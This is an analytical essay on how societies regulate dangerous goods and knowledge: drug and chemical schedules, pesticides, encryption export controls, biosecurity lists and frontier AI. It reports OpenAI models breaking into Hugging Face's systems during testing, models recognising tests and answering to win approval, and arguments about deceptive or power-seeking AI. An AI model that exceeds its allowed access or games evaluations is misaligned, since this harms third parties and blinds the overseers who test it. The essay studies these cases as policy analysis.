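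A drug placed in too strict a schedule tends to stay there. Researchers need special registration and secure storage to study a Schedule I drug, so they run fewer trials, and without trials it is hard to show the medical use that would move the drug out of Schedule I. Placing a drug in too loose a schedule leads more directly to deaths. Until 2014, painkillers that combine the opioid hydrocodone with a milder drug such as paracetamol were in Schedule III, so a patient could refill a prescription five times without seeing a doctor again. Americans took very large quantities of them during the opioid epidemic. After the DEA moved them to Schedule II, which allows no refills, prescriptions fell by about a fifth within a year.

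### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also uses schedules, but its ban does not depend on them. The treaty defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules and is legal at a waterworks, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb.

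The schedules decide how closely inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch each chemical.

| Schedule | What belongs there | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close relatives with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | At most one tonne in total per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
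| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes and also to make mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with countries outside the treaty |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that have served as weapons or can help to make them | Phosgene, used for plastics; hydrogen cyanide | Declarations for plants making more than 30 tonnes a year; some inspections |

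The Chemical Weapons Convention separates the question on which the FDA lost the tobacco case into two parts. It schedules chemicals by their hazard and the scale of their peaceful uses, which chemists and trade statisticians can establish. Whether someone has violated the treaty depends on what they intended the chemical for. Even Schedule 1 does not ban a chemical outright, and one of the nitrogen mustards it lists is also a cancer drug.

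Any member country can propose moving a chemical. The change takes effect if the OPCW's executive council recommends it and nobody objects within 90 days. Otherwise, all the members decide. They have seldom used this power. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. It was not on any schedule. The general purpose criterion still made its use illegal, but governments did not have to declare novichoks to inspectors as scheduled chemicals until June 2020, when their addition to Schedule 1 took effect.

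Mistakes in the strict direction have been smaller. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is in Schedule 1, so a country had to give 30 days' notice before sending any abroad. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test seafood and diagnose poisoning, and the delay hindered this work. In 1999 members dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of five milligrams or less.

The general purpose criterion covers chemicals missing from the list, but it is hard to enforce because inspectors, who can measure how much phosgene a factory holds, can seldom tell what a government intends to do with its chlorine. In 2023, almost five years after the attack, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

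### Pesticides

European and American pesticide regulators often read the same toxicology and reach different decisions, because European law gives more weight to hazard. Under a 2009 regulation, the European Union will not approve an active ingredient that disrupts hormones or that its classification system lists as a known or presumed cause of cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction. For most of these hazards, though not for mutagens, a company can try to show that people's exposure will be negligible, and regulators can allow a substance for up to five years if nothing else will control a serious danger to crops. A chemical that gets past these cut-offs still needs an ordinary risk assessment.

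The American statute instead forbids "unreasonable" risks, taking economic and social costs and benefits into account. Residues in food must meet a stricter test, a reasonable certainty of no harm. The EPA usually starts from a dose that does not hurt laboratory animals, say 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It divides that by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and often by a further 10 to protect children. Dividing by all three leaves a limit of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. If people eat an estimated 0.004, the pesticide passes. In Europe, if officials have listed the same chemical as a presumed human carcinogen, it is barred even at that exposure unless the company can get the exposure accepted as negligible.

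A pesticide can therefore lose its approval in the EU when scientists reclassify the substance, even if farmers use it as before. In the United States, it can lose approval when the estimated exposure or the tolerable dose changes, or when the benefits shrink. The EU, for example, lists the weedkiller glufosinate as presumed toxic to reproduction and let its approval lapse in 2018, while American farmers still spray it on large areas of crops.

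The United States adopted its own hazard cut-off in 1958, when the Delaney clause provided that no food additive is safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. The FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after high doses had given rats bladder tumours. Congress postponed the ban before it took effect and kept renewing the postponement. Scientists later found that the tumours arose in a way that does not apply to people. Breyer cited the saccharin episode in his tobacco dissent to warn against rigid readings of safety, and noted that the same logic could have banned herbal teas and mushrooms. Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause in 1996.

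A risk-based system fails differently. It can delay action, because people can dispute every estimate of exposure. In 2007 environmental groups asked the EPA to stop the use on food crops of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to damage in children's developing brains. The agency proposed to do so in 2015, changed its mind in 2017, and acted in 2021 after a court ordered it to decide. In 2023 another court set that decision aside, ruling that the EPA should have considered keeping some uses it had found safe. The EU had ended its approval of chlorpyrifos in January 2020. The saccharin ban would have deprived people of a sweetener, but if the scientists who worried about chlorpyrifos were right, the delay permanently reduced some children's intelligence.

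## Controls on dual-use knowledge: encryption and biology

Dual-use knowledge has both substantial legitimate uses and seriously harmful ones. It is hard to control mainly because a regulator can't withdraw a method that people have already read, as it could a pesticide. The US government has tried for about fifty years to control such knowledge in encryption and biology. It largely failed with encryption but has done somewhat better with biology, mostly where there was something physical to secure.

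### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments used encryption, so the United States could treat it as military equipment without much complaint. It listed encryption on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. This made encryption clearly useful to anyone who wanted to do business over a network.

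This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, recounts how the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography. The NSA then warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break export law. Newspapers portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA tried talking to academics instead, and the two sides agreed that some national security review of research was legitimate. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls, which lasted while most of the people affected were academics or intelligence officers.

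In the early 1990s, American software companies could generally export programs with encryption keys of no more than 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to find the 40-bit key to a session of the Netscape web browser in eight days. At that rate a 56-bit key would have taken him more than 1,400 years. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, but many of them used the weak export version because it was easier to get.

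The Clinton administration wanted encryption that was strong against everyone except the police. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police with legal authority to tap a call would obtain both halves and combine them to decrypt the call.

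Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone with a Clipper chip when the U.S. government held the keys, and a careful criminal could use other encryption. The cipher was secret, so outside experts could not test it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access to it. AT&T sold few of the telephones, many of them to the government, and the project ended within a few years.

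### Bernstein and the end of the controls

The export rules were also hard to defend in court. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing printed encryption programs, but not a floppy disk with the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, as an arms dealer would, and in 1995 he sued.

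Bernstein argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so publishing it is speech. The export rules required permission before publication. American courts allow this only with strict safeguards, such as clear standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge, and the rules had none of these. The government replied that it wanted to control what the code does, since a computer can turn it into a working encryption program. This is a serious argument, because most written instructions, such as recipes, need a person to carry them out. A trial judge nevertheless ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

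This decision did not end the controls by itself, though it often gets credit for doing so. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. Bernstein's suit ended in 2003 without a binding precedent. But in 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, so officials had good reason to expect more defeats.

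The government was already loosening its controls on encryption. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. That November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys. In January 2000 the department dropped its limits on key length. A company could sell retail products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review, and programmers could put open source code online if they notified the government.

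The remaining encryption controls come largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty, and China is not a member. Its control list still includes encryption above 56 bits but exempts published software and most mass-market products, so people can download a browser without a licence. The list also covers tools for breaking encryption, and in 2013 members added some hacking tools. The American draft rule on hacking tools was so broad that security researchers feared they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company. Members later added exemptions for security researchers.

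### What control cost, and what its loss cost

The controls first failed because software could be copied freely. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption software, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American licensing could stop American companies from competing with those products without keeping the products from anyone. Vermeer finds some evidence that the licensing did considerable economic harm.

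The controls also left lasting technical damage. Engineers had built the weak export-grade encryption into shared standards, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, which exposed people who had never bought an export product. Vermeer adds that the same practice contributed to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use.

Supporters of control can point to the access that intelligence agencies and police have lost. Vermeer thinks the rules very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. For an intelligence agency, several extra years of readable traffic are valuable even if the most careful targets escape. Police have lost access because telephones and messaging services now encrypt by default, and the company often has no key to hand over. The FBI claimed that it had failed to open nearly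 7,800 devices in one year, but later admitted that it had counted some more than once, and press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Even so, some of those devices must have been connected to terrible crimes. The best argument for escrow is probably that most criminals are careless, although it would not have caught those who took the trouble to use a foreign program. That benefit has to be weighed against the danger that a thief or a future government could abuse the stored keys.

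### Asilomar

Biologists, unlike cryptographers, asked for restrictions on their own work. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

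About 140 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments. Most were scientists, but lawyers, officials and journalists came too. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and microbes too weak to survive outside, and a few would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them two years later, as experience showed that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

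Vermeer attributes the success to a small community, a narrow technical question and institutions that researchers trusted. Funding also helped, because the NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw grants from scientists who ignored its guidelines. The NSA had no similar leverage over software companies.

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Vermeer classes genetic engineering at the time as not dual-use, though he warns that lessons from that period need care when applied today. The classification looks wrong even for 1975, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons. It had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty provides for no inspectors. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. Containment guidelines can prevent accidents among people who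 want to avoid them, but they don't restrain a government that wants biological weapons.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* uses early biotechnology to argue that self-policing by experts is never enough. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried public oversight instead. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After several months the panel recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards, which the city made law. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so public oversight cannot have done the industry much harm there.

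### Product or process

Once companies wanted to sell modified organisms, governments had to decide what should trigger a review. In 1986 the White House chose to regulate the product rather than the process, reasoning that any danger from a modified tomato would come from its traits, not from how it was made. No new law was necessary, because the FDA could check the tomato as food, the EPA could check any pesticide in it, and the Department of Agriculture could decide whether it threatened other plants. In 1990 the European Community, now the European Union, instead required an assessment and official consent before anyone could release an organism made by genetic modification, whatever its traits.

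A process rule is easy to apply because breeders know which technique they used, and it covers dangers nobody has foreseen. But it can treat two nearly identical plants differently. European law requires full review of a crop if engineers inserted a gene to make it resist a weedkiller, but exempts a crop with the same resistance if breeders produced it with older methods that use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations.

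American practice has not matched its principle very well either. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture decided that it did not need to regulate a mushroom gene-edited to brown more slowly. Its main reason was that the mushroom contained no DNA from a plant pest, which concerns the process used to make it. Two years later the EU's highest court ruled that edited organisms count as genetically modified, so the same mushroom would have needed full review in Europe. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many edited plants from most of those requirements, reasoning that ordinary breeding could have produced them.

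### Lists of agents and rules about experiments

The United States regulates the most dangerous microbes and poisons through a list. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. Congress responded by requiring a list of "select agents" and controlling their shipment. After someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the controls to possession. A laboratory that holds one of the roughly sixty agents must register, admit inspectors and report any loss, and its staff must pass an FBI check.

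The great advantage of such a list is that people can tell whether they are complying, because a laboratory can check whether it has anthrax in its freezer. But a list does not stop misuse by people who are authorized to handle what is on it. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from an army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately.

A list also misses organisms that become dangerous only after someone modifies them. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice while looking for a way to make mice infertile. Mousepox doesn't infect people and wasn't on any list of dangerous agents, but the result suggested that someone might modify a related human virus in a similar way. The list also controls samples, so it doesn't restrict published papers.

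The alternative is to ask what an experiment could do. American officials turned to this approach in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to those who needed them. Both papers appeared in full. The Dutch government had required the Dutch team to get an export licence before sending its paper to an American journal, much as the State Department had once required Bernstein to do.

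That month the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern". It covered federally funded experiments that both involved one of 15 listed agents and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease easier to spread or a vaccine ineffective. The policy would not have covered the mousepox work, which defeated a vaccine but used a virus that was not on the list. If the policy had required only one of the two conditions, it would have covered that work, along with a great deal of harmless work on the 15 agents.

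On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order stops federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries judged to have poor oversight, and suspends such funding in the United States until a new policy is in place. It defines this research by its effects on any infectious agent or toxin, rather than by a list of agents. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy and 90 days to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It missed both deadlines. In July 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including work on tuberculosis that many researchers considered routine.

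The tuberculosis projects show the weakness of a rule based on effects. Scientists may breed a drug-resistant strain to learn how to treat it, and whether that counts as dangerous depends on a forecast about which experts disagree. The Australian team would have forecast wrongly. The order also covers research that produces a listed effect unexpectedly, but by then the scientists already know the result, and a regulator can at most decide who else learns of it.

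### Weaknesses in encryption, 2026

The same decision arose in cryptography in late 2026. The government, which had wanted to restrict encryption in the 1990s, was now trying to contain knowledge of how to break it. AI companies had already published some findings of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, but neither affected any system in use.

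In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to take several years to move to those standards and now mean to finish in the first half of 2027. A few days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised operators of national security systems to speed up the same move immediately.

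The companies did not mention a pause in research. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) confirms the request but is not sure that every company complied. He reports that officials fear China could steal the work.

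The NSA is also considering permanent restrictions. Staff at AI companies might need security clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, and the agency might get the first look at any significant finding. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had proposed similar measures for the most advanced AI systems that companies use internally, including access limits that might depend on clearances. Those measures were meant mainly to prevent companies from losing control of the systems or gaining too much power from them. Giving the NSA the first look at cryptographic findings is awkward because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and could use a weakness before anyone repairs it.

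*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts part of this. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully. She objects to slowing the research itself, because people trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, expects the NSA's effort to fail for the second reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

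The joint statement contains good evidence for Goldwasser's second point, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third can probably find them too. Reuters's sources cite estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the work before Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced their own systems, and long before every hospital and small bank has replaced theirs.

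In the 1970s IBM and the NSA both knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, and they kept it secret for about 16 years, until academics rediscovered it. Other secrets have lasted less time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, secretly invented what became the best-known form of public-key cryptography, and three MIT researchers independently published it in 1977. Now that AI does much of the searching, a similar secret would probably last less than four years.

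Withholding the methods is still sensible, since even a few months' delay helps and defenders can replace a weak system without knowing how to attack it. A long pause in research is harder to justify, because the world is about to depend on the post-quantum standards and the companies that have stopped work are among those best able to check them for weaknesses. Replacing the old systems also won't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded, since they can be kept and read later.

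### When control holds

Vermeer compares encryption and genetic engineering with the internet and nuclear technology. He finds that control works best where physical things can be monitored, where entering the field is expensive, and where the people involved agree about the danger. Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make and can be counted by inspectors. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

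| Subject of control | Scarce physical input | Few suppliers | Agreement on the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes | Broad | Spread slowly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Partly: laboratories and cultures | No, but a few large funders | Broad among researchers | Pause and guidelines held |
| Select agents | Samples of the organism | Mostly registered laboratories | Fairly broad | Holds for samples, not for knowledge |
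| Encryption software, 1990s | None | No | Little outside government | Mostly gone by 2000 |
| AI research on code-breaking, 2026 | Large amounts of computing power | A few companies | Broad on secrecy, weak on a pause | Three companies reportedly paused |

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on the same conditions when its inspectors check declared chemical plants. In biology, the most promising physical control is screening made-to-order DNA, because a fairly small number of companies make most of it and can check orders against known pathogens. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA are weakening that control. Agreement among scientists can weaken too. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the first babies born from edited embryos, despite his country's regulations and years of warnings from other researchers. Some scientists then called for a global moratorium,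 but other leading scientists opposed it.

Vermeer warns that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and notes that an earlier call for one was promptly ignored, even by many who had signed it. The pause in cryptography research is much narrower. Only a few companies had to agree, and they already accepted that the findings were dangerous. The research also requires scarce computing power. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. But that power is needed mainly to find a weakness, and the finding itself may fit in a short paper. Export controls cannot stop an employee from remembering it.

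## Which category fits frontier AI

People who argue about how to regulate frontier AI usually compare it to something older. Some compare it to a computer or a pen, some to a medicine, and others to blasting or the atom bomb. Each comparison implies a rule, from no licensing for pens to no retail sale of plutonium. Still others think each comparison fits part of AI but none fits all of it.

### A general-purpose tool

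Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose device will never help someone do harm. A manufacturer couldn't build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat, for example. He adds that a model is only a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to a system that acts on the results. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" and that governments should therefore regulate risky uses, such as AI in medicine, rather than development.

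The point about guarantees is true of every product, and the law rarely requires one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, which a pen maker cannot do. Howard answers that such limits create a worse danger, because the few people with full access to a powerful model would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Others would try to steal the model, which is only a file. In a later passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard warns that if developers are liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams will build general-purpose models. These are real drawbacks of particular rules, but they don't affect where the harm comes from.

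Howard's claim about development is less convincing now than when it was made. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and an automated grader scores the results. So the model is already acting on computers while the company is still developing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during internal testing in July 2026. Howard could consistently reply that a model connected to tools is in use, whoever owns it, but then a rule that exempts development would exempt very little.

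Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a more careful version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. When someone asks for a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish marketing from fraud. Training it to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop determined criminals, so the main defences belong in email filters, browsers and staff training. This argument is convincing for fraud, but less so when the request itself provides the context, as with a request for complete instructions for making a nerve agent.

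Journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its risks. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not expect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that programs have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Those programs were free to anyone, and they helped defenders more than attackers. They concede that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Their reply deals with misuse better than with Thompson's point about surprise. Backups can help a hospital recover from an attack that nobody predicted, but the hospital can't patch a flaw until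 someone finds it.

### A useful product with side effects

American law already has a category for useful products that nobody knows how to make safe. The argument for putting frontier AI in this category is that its benefits are large, present knowledge cannot remove all of its harm, and tests before sale can show whether the benefits justify the remaining harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reasoned similarly in 2023 when it proposed overseeing the most capable models roughly as the FDA oversees medicines.

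Some of AI's benefits are well measured. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer was introducing an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers solved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained most. But AI can harm people who don't share its benefits, unlike a drug, whose side effects fall on the patient it is meant to help. The employer gets faster support staff, while a stranger whose data an agent exposes gets only the harm.

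The harm is also probably avoidable. The comment that protects vaccine makers covers only properly prepared products, and a developer that leaves its own safeguards off has not prepared its product properly.

Testing before sale is the weakest part of the comparison. A pill works the same way in a trial as it does after sale, but a model may behave differently when it is tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) includes selected transcripts in which models identified a set-up as a test and chose the answer they expected to earn approval. Another difficulty, which Bronwyn Howell raises in the AEI interview *Regulating AI*, is that a medicine's maker has contracts with the people who will handle it and can control the conditions of use, while an AI developer often doesn't know who will use its model or for what.

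### An abnormally dangerous activity

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, puts AI in the same category as blasting and nuclear waste. He starts from AI companies' own reports that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems. Guardrails help, he argues, but they will always be imperfect in a system this complex, so a serious risk remains even when everybody takes reasonable care. He concludes that whoever runs the model should pay for the damage without a trial over how careful they were. He would let a victim recover the full loss from either the company that hosts a model or the customer who uses it.

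This answer covers cases that the product categories miss. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule about products on sale would not have applied. By contrast, a contractor who blasts rock is liable even though they sell no product.

Porcaro treats the July incident as a perfect example, but it is an awkward one for his claim that care is not enough. OpenAI had not applied its usual protections to the tests, and Porcaro himself writes that the model had few safeguards. A judge who followed Posner's opinion on the Blue Island spill would say that negligence law can deal with a company that leaves its safeguards off. But the system meant to isolate the models failed because of previously unknown flaws, which reasonable care might not have found.

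Porcaro himself points out another weakness, that courts have applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property but not to stolen data. Until an AI system causes physical damage, courts would have to extend the doctrine to cover AI. An AI company could also argue that AI is in common use, as driving is. The judge who first heard the Blue Island case would probably have rejected that argument, because very few companies train frontier models.

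### Too dangerous beyond some level of ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies grow AI systems and do not build them piece by piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody understands what the numbers amount to.
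2. A system grown this way ends up pursuing things that its makers did not choose.
3. Training it to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it persistent in that pursuit.
4. A system far more capable than people could get its way against their opposition, and it would have other uses for the resources that keep them alive.
5. If the first such system goes wrong, nobody gets a second try.

Critics answer each step. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers can at least partly inspect a model's internal workings. Present chatbots mostly do what people ask, so their goals can't differ wildly from what their makers wanted. On persistence, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that agents trained to chase a single score will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. Gaining power over people also takes money, machinery and human cooperation,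 which existing institutions guard. Lesser failures should also come first, and engineers can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from a system too weak to take power may not carry over to one that could.

If they are right, a developer cannot remove the danger without losing the benefit. An AI that could cure cancer by itself would need to make long plans and overcome obstacles, and its operators might be among them. Nicotine plays a similar role in cigarettes, since it attracts buyers and also keeps them smoking.

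Yet most supporters of a ban do not call the danger permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to systems built with anything like present methods. Signatories of the public statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 call for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development can be safe, and strong public support. Proposals to ban cigarettes, by contrast, are not meant to last only until scientists make smoke harmless. In legal terms, the case for an AI ban is closer to the claim that a product is unavoidably unsafe and its danger outweighs any possible benefit.

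It also concerns a product that does not yet exist. Connor Leahy, an AI company founder who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments could negotiate separately over its "dual-use precursors", according to openparliament.ca. That would require a limit on what counts as a precursor. *Keep The Future Human* proposes looking for systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability, and regards systems that lack at least one of these as manageable tools. An auction bot is autonomous but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak. The distinction is fairly clear in theory, but companies have an incentive to build systems with all three because customers pay more for them.

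### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of strict control often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the same committee that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong but some were right, and that governments treat nuclear weapons very differently from the internet (transcript at openparliament.ca). His argument is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses all such warnings, but it does not show which kind of technology AI is.

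*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They justify the comparison mainly by the scale of the possible harm and because both technologies have peaceful and military uses. They also agree on many differences. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from the start. AI is software that changes quickly, and inspectors would struggle to check what a model can do. After Hiroshima, people agreed on what an atom bomb does, but there is no such agreement about AI.

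The comparison with nuclear technology is weakest on materials. Nuclear controls work because they restrict rare materials like enriched uranium, and AI needs none. Some researchers propose controlling advanced computer chips instead, because few companies make them. But chips aren't radioactive, so they're harder to detect, and once someone has used them to train a model, anyone with a copy of the model can run it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that rival countries can match the most capable models within months. If so, chip controls may delay the spread of such models but not prevent it.

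Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI accidents with nuclear power accidents. A country with careless reactors mostly harms itself, so countries have little reason to compete by cutting corners on safety. This reasoning fits self-driving cars but fits software agents less well, since OpenAI's models broke into the systems of a company that had no part in the tests.

The bomb is also a poor comparison for AI because their harm comes from different sources. A bomb's destructive power is the only reason to own one, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows what fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead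 permanent. China would presumably see an AI treaty drafted by the leading American companies the same way.

### No single category

A regulator could also stop looking for a single label. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose separate limits for separate harms. In their three examples, people misuse a model for help with weapons of mass destruction, a model itself goes wrong by deceiving the people testing it, and mass misinformation gradually damages society as a whole. These harms arise in such different ways that a threshold for one is little help in setting the others.

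They assume that evaluators can measure a dangerous ability before it does harm, but call capability an "(imperfect) proxy" for risk. A model that could help with an attack is less dangerous with good safeguards than a weaker model with none. Their categories also overlap. If a criminal uses a highly autonomous model in a cyberattack, both the misuse and the model's own behaviour matter. If models can deceive evaluators, every other threshold becomes less reliable.

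OpenAI now favours sorting by capability. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory rules, including tests of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) before deployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The stage at which a rule applies matters as much as the capability that triggers it. In July, a check before deployment would have come too late, because the main model was never going to be deployed. Other items on OpenAI's list, such as compulsory monitoring and prompt notice when a model gets round security controls, could apply earlier.

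### Three harms and the four tests

The four tests that separate cigarettes from encryption give different results for three harms that the same AI model might do.

| Harm | In ordinary use? | Can redesign or care remove it and keep the benefit? | Legitimate uses of the ability | Who gets hurt, and by whose act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
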